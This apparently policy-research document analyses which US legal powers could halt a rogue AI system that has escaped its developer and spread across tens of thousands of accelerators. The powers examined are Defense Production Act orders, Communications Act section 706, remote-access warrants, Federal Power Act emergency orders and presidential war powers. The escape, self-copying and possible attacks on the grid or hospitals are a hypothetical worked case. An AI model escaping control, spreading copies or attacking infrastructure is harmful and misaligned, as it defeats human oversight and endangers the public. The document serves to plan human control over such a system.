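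New firmware is closer to a retrained model. NVIDIA writes firmware regularly, and officials would say they were ordering another version of an existing product. But this version would let someone shut off the chip remotely, and NVIDIA has publicly promised that no one can do that to its chips. Even if NVIDIA wanted to help, it would need time to write and test the firmware.

The government could not avoid these problems by taking the maker's signing key. The original Act contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. If an allocation order required the maker to hand over its key permanently, the maker could argue that the order was a requisition, which the Act no longer authorizes.

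As the first row of the table suggests, the government could also use the Act to stop the chips by renting them. An agency could place a rated order with a cloud company for all the computing time on the infected machines, displacing other customers, and then ask the company to turn the machines off. The company would be supplying its usual service on its usual terms. Renting 25,000 accelerators for a week at $2 per chip per hour would cost $8.4 million.

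Using a rated order to buy computing time and waste it has several weaknesses. The agency would need money that Congress had made available for such a purpose. Commerce's rules bar an agency from using a rated order to buy more than it needs, and the company could dispute whether the agency needs computing time it plans to waste. A developer that uses all its chips for its own models could refuse, because the rules generally let a company reject orders for a service it provides only to itself. The idea is untested, but it relies on the part of the Act that courts are least likely to question.

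### Planning a halt with industry

Companies might prefer to agree in advance on how they would stop a rogue system. Chip makers could agree to sign stop commands on request. Cloud companies could share signs of infection, decide who has authority to shut down a site, and refuse to rent machines to accounts the system controls. But competitors who agree to withdraw computing from the market risk an antitrust case, because antitrust law is strict about agreements to restrict output.

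Section 708 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) offers a way around this by letting the government organize voluntary agreements between competitors and detailed plans for carrying them out. Unlike Title I, it is permanent (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), so it would survive a lapse on 11 December.

Setting up an agreement takes several steps:

1. The President, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparedness for it.
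2. The government publishes rules for drafting the agreement and invites companies to meetings that a federal official chairs. It normally announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and keeps a full record.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the same purpose.
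4. The agreement takes effect when the government publishes it, and lasts up to five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows the agreement can then use it as a defence in an antitrust case. The company must prove that it stayed within the terms, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to break antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defence against breach of contract claims when the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. A cloud company that cut off paying customers would need both defences. Section 707 separately protects companies that comply with orders under the Act.

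The process is too slow to begin during an emergency. In June 2026, Trump delegated this power to the Defense Secretary so that weapons makers could work together on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that officials had already spent nine months preparing it.

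Joining an agreement is also voluntary, and a company that joined might still hesitate when asked to turn off its most valuable machines. The antitrust defence applies only to American federal and state law, so a foreign data-centre company would still need to consider its own country's competition law. The main advantage would be speed among companies that wanted to cooperate, because they would already know whom to call, which machines to stop and in what order, and their lawyers would have approved the plan months earlier.

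### Penalties for disobeying

The Act's own penalties for disobedience are light. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company renting out 25,000 chips at $2 an hour would earn $10,000 in 12 minutes. The general federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for an organization to $200,000, or to twice its gain or others' losses from the offence, if that is greater. Executives would still face at most a year in prison, compared with up to 20 years under IEEPA.

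The government can also ask a court to order compliance, under 50 U.S.C. 4556. A company that ignored the court's order would face contempt, which can bring substantial daily fines. Either side could be in court within hours. Bullock expected that if Anthropic had received a formal order, it would have obeyed under protest and immediately asked for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. If the owner of infected chips did the same, the machines would be off while the judge decided, as officials would want.

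### The Act in the worked case

Officials would first need to know which machines the rogue system occupied. Title VII lets the government demand information from companies for national defense, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on training and safety tests. This power, unlike the similar one in IEEPA, does not require a foreign interest. Officials could therefore order the owner of the 25,000 domestic accelerators to provide a complete list, though an owner who had lost control of the system would probably do so voluntarily.

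Officials would then use an allocation order to tell the owner to stop using those machines until a clean-up team had checked them. This order is a firmer legal basis for stopping all 25,000 than IEEPA or export control law. It does not need a stop command, because the owner's staff can shut the machines down. The main legal risk is that a court would read "allocate" as requiring that someone else get to use the chips. If part of the site was a cloud business, a priority order to rent those machines would give officials a second argument.

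The Act would be harder to apply to the 10,000 accelerators that an American company owns abroad. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and Title I does not mention machines overseas. The government could argue that it was regulating what managers did at the company's American headquarters, especially if they could turn off the foreign sites from there.

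For the 5,000 foreign-owned chips, the Act could work only through the American maker. If the chips accepted a stop command, an order to send it would concern a service performed in the United States, though the maker could object that it had sold that service only to owners. If the chips, like NVIDIA's, did not accept a stop command, the Act would be of little use.

All of this assumes that Title I is in force. If the system escaped on 12 December and Congress had not renewed the Act, officials could not issue an allocation order or place a rated order. They could rely only on any voluntary agreement the companies had already made.

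## The Communications Act: closing radio stations, wire facilities and perhaps data centres

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 has no expiry date, so the President could still use it if the DPA lapsed. It lets him close certain communications sites, remove their equipment or put a government department in control of them. If a data centre counted as one of those sites, officials could shut it down without arguing that "allocate" in the DPA can mean "do not use".

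The section's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, treats radio and wires differently.

| | Subsection (c): radio | Subsection (d): wires |
|---|---|---|
| What the President must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency (he may also act to preserve American neutrality) | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What he may close | Radio stations, and devices whose emissions could guide navigation beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
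| When the power ends | No fixed limit on a closure | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

Nearly all data-centre traffic travels through wires or optical fibre, and an AI emergency is more likely to be a national emergency than a war. The President could therefore easily use the radio power but would gain little from it. The wire power would be more useful, but the President might not be able to meet the legal conditions for using it.

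### Wartime origins

The radio power dates from the Radio Act of 1912. President Wilson relied on it during the First World War to put the country's radio stations under the Navy, as the law professor David Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* Congress kept a similar power when it wrote the Communications Act.

The 1934 Act let the President close radio stations but not telephone or telegraph facilities. Congress added the power over wire facilities, subsection (d), on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The radio power already covered public peril, disaster and other national emergencies, but Congress left these out of the wire power. A court would probably treat the omission as deliberate. If so, a President who closed wire facilities in a peacetime emergency would be in Justice Jackson's third category, acting against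 the implied will of Congress.

Congress rewrote subsection (c) in October 1951, during the Korean War, to cover "devices" as well as stations (U.S. Congress, *An Act To further amend the Communications Act of 1934*, 1951). Enemy bombers could find a city by steering towards its radio transmitters. That December President Truman authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to prepare for this, which led to the civil defence plan CONELRAD. In an air raid, most stations would have gone silent and the rest would have shared two frequencies, so that a pilot could not tell one city from another.

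The government has precedents for using section 706 in a declared war, but none of them involved computers. Notes in the U.S. Code record an order by President Roosevelt of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which Truman revoked in 1947. Roosevelt issued a similar order for wire facilities in March 1942. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, by a telecommunications lawyer, nevertheless claims that no President has ever used any of the section's war powers, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* makes the same claim about subsection (c).

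### Why an AI chip probably falls outside subsection (c)

Subsection (c) lets the President close a device only if it can emit radio energy between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". AI accelerators meet the first condition, because every working computer chip gives off some radio energy and an accelerator's clock runs at one to two gigahertz. Without the second condition, the President could close any accelerator in the country, along with every laptop.

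An accelerator almost certainly fails that test. At frequencies above 960 megahertz, FCC rules limit the stray emissions of business computing equipment to 300 microvolts per metre, measured 10 metres away. Field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so at five miles (about 8,050 metres) it would be at most 0.37 microvolts per metre, even with no walls in the way. The radio beacons that aircraft commonly use are meant to provide at least 90 microvolts per metre throughout their range, about 240 times as much. A hall full of servers emits more than a single server, but the statute's wording applies the test to each device. The noise also carries no signal that a pilot could use to identify the building it came from.

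The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reads the subsection more broadly. It suggests that "device" could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centres used for AI, and says the power applies when they run AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". On that reading, the usefulness of the software matters more than the strength of the emissions, so a chip might qualify because it ran a model that could plan a flight path. The memorandum says that courts probably would not agree and that a President is unlikely to use the subsection to oversee AI.

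The five-mile condition is a strong reason for that doubt, because a distance requirement makes sense for a radio signal but not for a program that plans routes. The history also supports the narrower reading, since Congress was worried about bombers following radio signals. Executive Functions' *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech*, a 2026 commentary on whether the President could use subsection (c) against broadcasters, relies on the same wording and history, and adds that the major questions doctrine would count against him. The doctrine would be at least as great an obstacle to closing data centres under a law about radio beacons.

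Subsection (c) also lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for any device that emits radio energy, without the five-mile condition. He might try to lower the permitted emissions of AI chips to zero, which would make it unlawful to run them. But subsection (g) bars him from making any change that the FCC could not lawfully make itself, and the FCC's power over such equipment concerns interference with radio communication. A limit meant to halt chips that do not interfere with radio would fall outside that power.

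The President could use subsection (c) against a data centre's actual radio links, such as a satellite terminal on the roof. But it is unclear from the grammar whether the five-mile condition applies to stations as well as devices. If it does, the subsection might not cover a small terminal with a narrow beam.

### Is a data centre a "facility for wire communication"?

Subsection (d) has no navigational test, so the outcome depends on what "wire communication" means. The *1934 Communications Act* defines the term (now at 47 U.S.C. 153) as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection between a point of origin and a point of reception. The definition also covers everything "incidental to such transmission", including facilities, apparatus and services that receive, forward or deliver communications.

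The government could argue that an AI data centre does this, because its machines receive customers' questions and deliver answers by cable. It could also point out that the accelerators exchange signals with one another over thousands of cables.

The argument about internal cables is too broad, because it would make every office computer and factory robot a communications facility. The Act also applies to interstate and foreign communication, which does not include signals sent from one rack to the next.

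The owners' best answer to the rest of the argument is that transmission ends when a user's question reaches the data centre. *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) supports them. The FCC had ordered makers of digital televisions to include a feature that limited copying of broadcasts. A federal appeals court struck down the order because the Act's definitions cover receiving equipment only while it is taking part in a transmission, and the FCC was trying to control what televisions did with a programme after the transmission ended. An accelerator likewise does its work after the question arrives and before the answer leaves. The case concerned the FCC's powers, not the President's, but both depend on the same definitions.

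Regulators have also distinguished communication from data processing for more than fifty years. In 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing, even when customers reached the computer by telephone line. In 1980 it separated "basic" services, which only carry a customer's information, from "enhanced" services, in which a computer processes it. Congress adopted a similar division in 1996 between a "telecommunications service", which carries information unchanged, and an "information service", which offers a way to generate, store, transform or process it. An AI model that writes an answer easily fits the definition of an information service.

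On 2 January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that companies selling internet access provide an information service under the 1996 definitions. It therefore struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which required those companies to treat all traffic alike. If a company that mainly carries other people's data provides an information service, one that sells computing surely does too.

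The ruling is of limited help to data-centre owners, though, because subsection (d) does not use the term "telecommunications service". An information service can still involve wire communication. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), for example, Comcast conceded that its internet service was interstate communication by wire, although the FCC did not classify it as a telecommunications service.

The ruling does weaken a concern that Opderbeck raised about net neutrality. He warned that by claiming broad authority over the internet, the FCC might also strengthen the President's claim to control it under section 706. That link matters most where the President's power depends on FCC rules or on legal status as a "carrier", and the power to close a wire facility depends on neither.

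The most natural reading is therefore that a data centre's fibre lines, routers and switches are facilities for wire communication, and its accelerators probably are not. This distinction would be hardest to draw at a site such as One Wilshire in Los Angeles, an office tower where hundreds of networks connect to one another. The whole tower might count as a communications facility, and subsection (d) lets the President remove a closed facility's "apparatus and equipment". Government lawyers could argue that this includes accelerators that a tenant keeps a few floors above the routers. A rural warehouse used only to train models would be much further from the ordinary meaning of a facility for wire communication.

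### Closing the network while the chips keep running

If subsection (d) covers only the network equipment, an order under it would isolate the rogue AI system without stopping it. The order also would not retrieve anything the system had already sent out.

Isolating a site could still be very valuable, and officials might need only the few network companies that serve it to obey. But it would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the emergency. If the operator normally controls its machines remotely, closing the links would lock out its own staff too, so somebody would have to go in and switch the machines off by hand.

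If a court accepted the whole data centre as a wire facility, officials could close the building and remove the chips, or put a government department in charge of the site if the government paid just compensation. Even then, the subsection would not clearly let them order a chip maker to sign a stop command or write new firmware, because the maker's signing key is not a communications facility.

### What counts as a threat of war

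Neither section 706 nor the rest of the Act defines "war". In *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, an essay for CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law, former FCC official Matthew Conaty argues that this leaves the President too free. Federal regulations define a "wartime emergency" circularly, as one in which the President may use his powers under section 706. The Annenberg School for Communication's summary of Conaty's research, *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, suggests that "war" could even include conflicts in cyberspace.

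Conaty relies partly on *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). Wilson had taken over the country's telephone lines in 1918 under a resolution of Congress, and South Dakota challenged the rates federal officials set. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the takeover was justified, reasoning that judges could not review a claim that the President had abused a power he did have. The case is weaker support for a President who invents a war, because Congress had declared war on Germany and nobody disputed that the war existed.

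A President could assert a threat of war more easily than an actual war. Subsection (d) also does not expressly require the closure to be related to the threat, only that it be "necessary in the interest of the national security and defense". A President could therefore proclaim a threat of war during a tense dispute with a foreign country, then close wire facilities to contain an AI system that an American company had lost control of. The text might barely allow this, but the owners would call it a pretext, and they could point to Congress's decision in 1942 to leave ordinary emergencies out of the subsection.

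Most of Conaty's work concerns subsection (a), which lets the President give some communications priority over others during a war. He fears that a President could use it to slow down disfavoured websites or the data centres behind them. The subsection would be little use for a halt. A regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.213.0 Authority* confirms that the power exists only while the United States is at war, so a threat of war is not enough. The power also applies only to a "carrier", a term that now fits internet providers poorly because of the Sixth Circuit ruling.

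### The 2010 dispute over an "internet kill switch"

The broadest official claims about section 706 come from the debate over S. 3480, a cybersecurity bill that Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced in June 2010. The bill would have let the President order emergency measures at vital private networks, which critics called an internet kill switch. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the President could shut down or limit traffic on private systems, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

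Lieberman replied that the President already had that authority. In his statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, he said section 706 "arguably" allowed a President to take over or shut down much of the nation's communications when an attack was under way or imminent. He compared the existing power to a sledgehammer and his bill to a scalpel. *Myth v Reality* (2011), a fact sheet defending the bill, called the existing power "nearly unchecked".

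The bill's supporters had a reason to describe section 706 broadly, since a broad reading made their own proposal look like a restraint, and they did not always read the section carefully. Alan Paller, in *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934*, quoted subsection (c) as the existing switch, but the passage he quoted is about suspending FCC rules and ends just before the power to close stations and the five-mile condition.

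The committee's formal report on the bill was more cautious (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010*, 2010). The committee thought the President could take over wire communications and shut a network down. But it doubted that he could order a smaller step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or direct a company outside the communications sector, such as a power producer. A Department of Homeland Security official had told the committee only that the government believed it "may" have authority under section 706 and other laws.

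Both of the committee's doubts would apply to a President's order to halt chips. Sending a stop command to selected machines is a smaller step than closing a network, and a company that trains AI models is arguably outside the communications sector. The committee's 2010 opinion does not bind a court interpreting words from 1942, but the chips' owners could point out that even senators who read the section broadly thought it did not go this far.

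S. 3480, which never became law, would have limited emergency measures to 30 days at a time and required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected that the bill did not curb section 706. After the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests in January 2011, the bill's three sponsors condemned the shutdown and distinguished their bill from it, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011).

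### Proposals to narrow the section

Later proposals sought to limit section 706 directly. A bill from Anna Eshoo, then a member of the House, would have let the President act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means (Rep. Eshoo's office, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*). The President would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would have lapsed 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including a quarter of the minority party's members in each.

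Those limits would suit a short, narrow order to isolate one data centre. They would be risky if the clean-up took longer than two days and Congress could not agree, because the site's links could then reopen with the system still running inside. The bill would also protect companies from lawsuits for obeying. Section 706 now expressly gives that protection only to carriers that follow a priority order under subsection (a).

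Senator Rand Paul's Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020 was meant to stop Presidents from using emergency powers to take over or cut off the internet. Conaty prefers to keep the powers but tie the meaning of "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending American forces into combat, and to add protection for free speech and a fast route to court. Congress has adopted none of these changes.

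### Giving the order and punishing disobedience

Executive Order 13618, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates most of the section's powers to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the President's science adviser. The Director could run a closure once the President has issued whatever proclamation and findings the section requires.

According to Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?*, the government's secret collection of draft emergency orders includes the use of Section 706. Such a draft could save officials hours, although one written for broadcasters or telephone companies might not fit a data centre.

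The penalties are even lighter than the DPA's. Under subsection (h), a company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, which the owner of 25,000 accelerators renting at $2 an hour would earn in six minutes. The general federal sentencing law could raise that maximum, as it does for the DPA. An individual faces up to $1,000 and a year in prison. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which would not cover a company that disobeyed just to keep its customers. Because the fine is so small, the government's ability to close a facility with its own officers would matter more than the threat of prosecution.

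### Section 706 in the worked case

The worked case involves no known foreign actor, so it is a national emergency but not obviously a war or a threat of war. The President could use subsection (c) immediately, but only against radio links. He would have to proclaim a state or threat of war before acting against cables.

| What officials close | What they would need | Effect on the accelerators |
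|---|---|---|
| Satellite and other radio links at the US site | A national emergency | 25,000 keep running and stay connected by fibre |
| Fibre lines into the US site | A state or threat of war | 25,000 keep running but cannot spread copies by wire |
| The whole US data centre | A state or threat of war, and a court that accepts the site as a wire facility | 25,000 stop |
| American ends of undersea cables | A state or threat of war | 15,000 abroad keep running and can still spread copies abroad |

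Closing the undersea cables would be far out of proportion to the result. It would cut off most of the country's communication with other continents, while the 15,000 accelerators abroad could still reach the rest of the world. The President has no clear power under section 706 to close the foreign data centres, since nothing in Title 47 suggests that Congress meant to include wire facilities in other countries.

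If investigators traced the escape to a hostile government, a President could then proclaim a threat of war with some credibility, and the network companies could disconnect the domestic site within the hour. Its 25,000 accelerators would still be running. If the owner refused to switch them off, officials would have to persuade a judge that a law about telephone and telegraph facilities also covers the computers connected to them.

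## Court warrants, electricity orders and the President's own power

Most of the orders considered so far depend on a company to carry them out, but a search warrant lets federal agents act on a machine themselves, and the owner may learn about it only afterwards. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used warrants to delete malicious software from thousands of privately owned American computers over the internet.

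### Remote-access warrants

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. A magistrate judge can normally issue a warrant only for property in their own district, one of 94 in the country. That made it hard to pursue malicious software that had infected computers across many districts. In April 2016 the Supreme Court sent Congress a change that would let investigators search computers in many districts at once, as the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains. Congress did not block the change, and it took effect that December.

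The new paragraph, 41(b)(6), printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, lets one judge approve remote searches outside the judge's own district if somebody has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if agents are investigating criminal damage to computers under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5) and the damaged machines are in at least five districts. Agents can then search the machines' storage and "seize or copy" the information in it. The FBI treats deleting malicious code as part of seizing it.

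The FBI did this in April 2021, after hackers broke into servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left small programs, called web shells, that let them return. Server owners removed thousands of the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March, according to the Justice Department (2021). The Washington Times (2021) reported that a court order dated 9 April let the FBI copy and remove one hacking group's remaining web shells. The department announced the operation four days later. The FBI did not repair the flaws that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software.

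In December 2023 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious software from hundreds of American home and office routers. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been using the routers to disguise attacks on infrastructure. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the hackers' network, though an owner could undo the block by restarting the router. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

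A longer operation targeted PlugX, a program that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files. French police had gained access to the server that controlled it. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Each warrant covered 14 days, and the department asked to delay telling owners until January 2025 so that the hackers would not have time to adapt (the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*).

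These dates are a poor guide to how fast a judge would act in an emergency. The Exchange order came 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, but officials and Microsoft spent much of that time trying to get owners to clean their own servers. Judges can take applications by telephone, as one did for PlugX. Agents who had the evidence ready could probably get a warrant within hours.

### From deleting code to disabling a chip

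In the PlugX case, the FBI told the judge it had tested the deletion and found that no legitimate function or file was affected. The warrant did not authorize agents to seize any physical property. Disabling a processor would stop the owner's legitimate work along with the malicious program, so officials could not give a judge the same assurance.

The rule's wording is another obstacle. Paragraph (b)(6) covers storage media and stored information. Agents could argue for deleting a copy of a rogue AI system from a machine's memory because the copy is stored information, but they cannot "seize or copy" a chip's ability to calculate.

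Prosecutors could answer that the paragraph only determines which judge may issue the warrant, so it does not need to mention disabling a chip. The Advisory Committee on the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure (2015) described the change as one about venue. Chief Judge Beryl Howell has called Rule 41(b) a procedural requirement rather than a substantive one, in a passage quoted in a decision on FindLaw. In 1977 the Supreme Court read Rule 41 flexibly enough to cover devices that record dialled telephone numbers, which the rule did not then mention. The router operation had also already gone beyond deletion by changing how the machines communicated.

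If the paragraph only determines which judge can issue the warrant, as the venue argument holds, it gives agents no power to disable anything, and prosecutors must find that power elsewhere. They must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Ramirez* (1998) that unnecessary destruction of property during a search can violate the Amendment even when the entry was lawful. A judge might allow agents to pause a chip for an hour while they deleted the rogue system. Permanently disabling the chip would be much harder to justify if deletion was enough. The earlier operations offer little guidance because the judges who approved them heard only from the government.

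An ordinary warrant for the building would be a firmer basis for stopping the chips. Rule 41(c) lets agents seize evidence of a crime and property used to commit it, and the hardware can qualify as both. Agents could enter a data centre, switch off the infected machines and keep them off while they copied the evidence. The owner need not be a suspect, because the Supreme Court allowed the search of an innocent third party's premises in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). Such a warrant does not depend on a stop command and works even if all the machines are in one district.

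Every search warrant of this kind requires probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, which is hard to show when an AI system escapes by accident. Section 1030(a)(5) punishes people who intentionally damage a computer, or who intentionally break into one and cause damage. An AI system is not legally a person, and a company that lost control of its system did not intend the break-in or the damage. Evidence that an employee or a hacker released the system on purpose would largely solve this problem, but the mere possibility would not be enough.

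A warrant lets agents act but does not oblige a chip maker to help them. To compel that help, prosecutors would need an order under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their own jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered whether the company was too remote from the case, whether helping would burden it unreasonably, and whether the FBI needed the help. It also considered whether the order was consistent with what Congress had decided. In February 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The same month a judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case, partly because Congress had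 considered such duties and not imposed them. The FBI got into the gunman's phone another way before a higher court could rule. A chip maker that already had a working stop command could send it with little effort, as the telephone company could help with little effort, but an order to write new firmware would raise the same dispute as the California order to Apple. Either order would have to support a valid warrant.

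### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

If agents could not get a warrant, officials might try to cut the data centre's electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy require companies to connect their facilities temporarily, or to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. He can do this during a war, or when he determines that there is an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, of generating or transmission facilities, or of fuel or water for power stations, or by "other causes". He does not have to give notice or hold a hearing.

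The section sets no general time limit. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Energy Department issued only 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 but has issued 61 in the last two years. A company that follows an order is protected from liability even if a court later cancels it, so a power company would have little reason to hesitate.

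Several of the 2026 orders concern data centres. On 17 May PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C., asked for help during unusually hot weather. It expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at the next day's peak. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued on 18 May, let PJM direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators, but only when it would otherwise have to cut off customers or had already begun to. The order exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and military sites, among others, and expired on 20 May.

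The department had given the Texas grid operator the same power from 24 to 27 January (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generators ran in February during three emergency orders for Florida. PJM received another order for 30 June to 3 July (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order from October 2026, which ran until 16 October (UA.News, *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*).

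Under these orders, a data centre switches to another source of electricity and its chips keep running. The Secretary wants the centre to draw less from the grid so that homes and hospitals do not lose power. In a severe shortage, grid operators can also disconnect customers, possibly including data centres, under their ordinary reliability rules. The purpose there is also to balance supply and demand.

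To use section 202(c) against a rogue AI system, the government would have to argue that "other causes" covers an emergency unrelated to the power supply. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, makes that very difficult. On 11 September the court cancelled an order that had kept an old Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. It held that the section applies where inadequate electricity supply risks substantial harm, and only if the danger requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) notes that the department's regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Mehta's *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* (2026)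 reports that in November the department was asking the full court to rehear the case.

Even if the department won, it would have only the powers the section lists, which are all powers to make electricity flow. The Secretary might direct a utility to deliver a data centre's share of electricity to someone else, but he could not easily order the owner to turn off its backup generators, because the section lets him require generation and does not mention forbidding it. The section also does not contain the word "disconnect", which appears in the August 2026 bulk-power order under IEEPA.

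Officials could claim that the chips themselves were straining the grid, but the chips would seldom draw enough power to support that claim. If an accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 25,000 of them draw 35 megawatts. That is 0.6 per cent of the reserves that PJM considered too small in May, so a court would probably see the shortage as a pretext.

### Attacks on the grid and section 215A

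Section 215A of the Federal Power Act fits an AI emergency better if the system threatens the grid. It applies in a "grid security emergency", which under the U.S. Code includes a malicious act, carried out by electronic communication, that could disrupt the devices or networks on which critical electric infrastructure depends. The disruption must also significantly harm that infrastructure's reliability. Imminent danger of the act and of the harmful disruption is enough. Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and physical attacks can also qualify.

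The President must first identify the emergency in a written directive to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary can then order, without notice or a hearing, the emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. Utility Dive reports that an order expires within 15 days, though the Secretary may reissue it with the President's authorization.

The Secretary could more plausibly order someone to switch equipment off under section 215A, which does not limit him to a list of verbs about supplying power. It also covers more people than section 202(c). According to the eCFR, section 202(c) applies to entities that own or operate facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. Under separate rules in the eCFR, section 215A orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. A large data centre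 connected to high-voltage lines is arguably a user of them.

If a rogue AI system in that data centre were breaking into the computers that control power stations, the Secretary could order the utility to disconnect the site and could try ordering the owner to shut down the machines behind the attack. Both orders would protect the grid, which is the section's purpose. The owner might object that a "malicious act" requires a person with bad intentions. The government could reply that Congress was concerned with the danger to the grid and did not say who must cause it, but no court has decided the point. The government's argument would fail for machines that posed no threat to the grid, even if the same AI system were using them to attack banks or hospitals.

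### Repelling a sudden attack

If no statute fits, government lawyers could fall back on the President's constitutional duty to defend the country. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, the delegates changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it. According to James Madison's notes, they did this so that the President would be free to repel sudden attacks.

The leading precedent is the *Prize Cases* (1863). In April 1861, while Congress was not in session, President Lincoln ordered a blockade of southern ports, and the Navy captured private ships that tried to pass. The owners sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in most of the cases, by five votes to four, and held that a President must meet a war with force without waiting for Congress to declare it a war. The decision could help the government defend a chip halt because the attack came from inside the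 country and the President's response included seizing private property.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Court treated the ships as enemy property or as blockade runners in a civil war, while the owner of an infected data centre is neither an enemy nor helping one. Lincoln also had some support from Congress. Laws of 1795 and 1807 let the President use the militia and the armed forces against insurrection, and Congress approved his wartime orders in the summer of 1861. The Court relied on those laws as well as on the Constitution.

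The owners would respond by citing *Youngstown*, in which the Court held that a President cannot take over private industry at home without a statute. Justice Jackson wrote in that case that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief of the armed forces, but not of the country's industries. A halt order to an American data centre looks much more like Truman's seizure of the steel mills than a naval blockade.

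Still, *Youngstown* leaves the government some arguments for acting in an emergency. The steel shortage would have taken time to develop, and other laws offered Truman ways to deal with the strike. In a separate opinion, Justice Clark agreed that the seizure was unlawful but thought that a President has extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure for it. Three dissenting justices would have upheld the seizure. If a rogue system were shutting down hospitals, and agents could stop it by switching off one building for a few hours, a court might accept the shutdown as defence against an attack. It would be far less likely to accept an indefinite halt, or a halt of machines that were not involved in the attack.

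The President has more freedom to act abroad. Section 394 of title 10 of the United States Code provides for the Defense Secretary, when properly authorized, to conduct military operations in cyberspace to defend the country and its allies. The statute gives attacks by foreign powers as only one example, so officials could argue that the military may disable a machine in another country that is attacking American computers, even if no government is behind the attack. The host country might regard that as a violation of its sovereignty.

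### Why federal cybersecurity directives do not help

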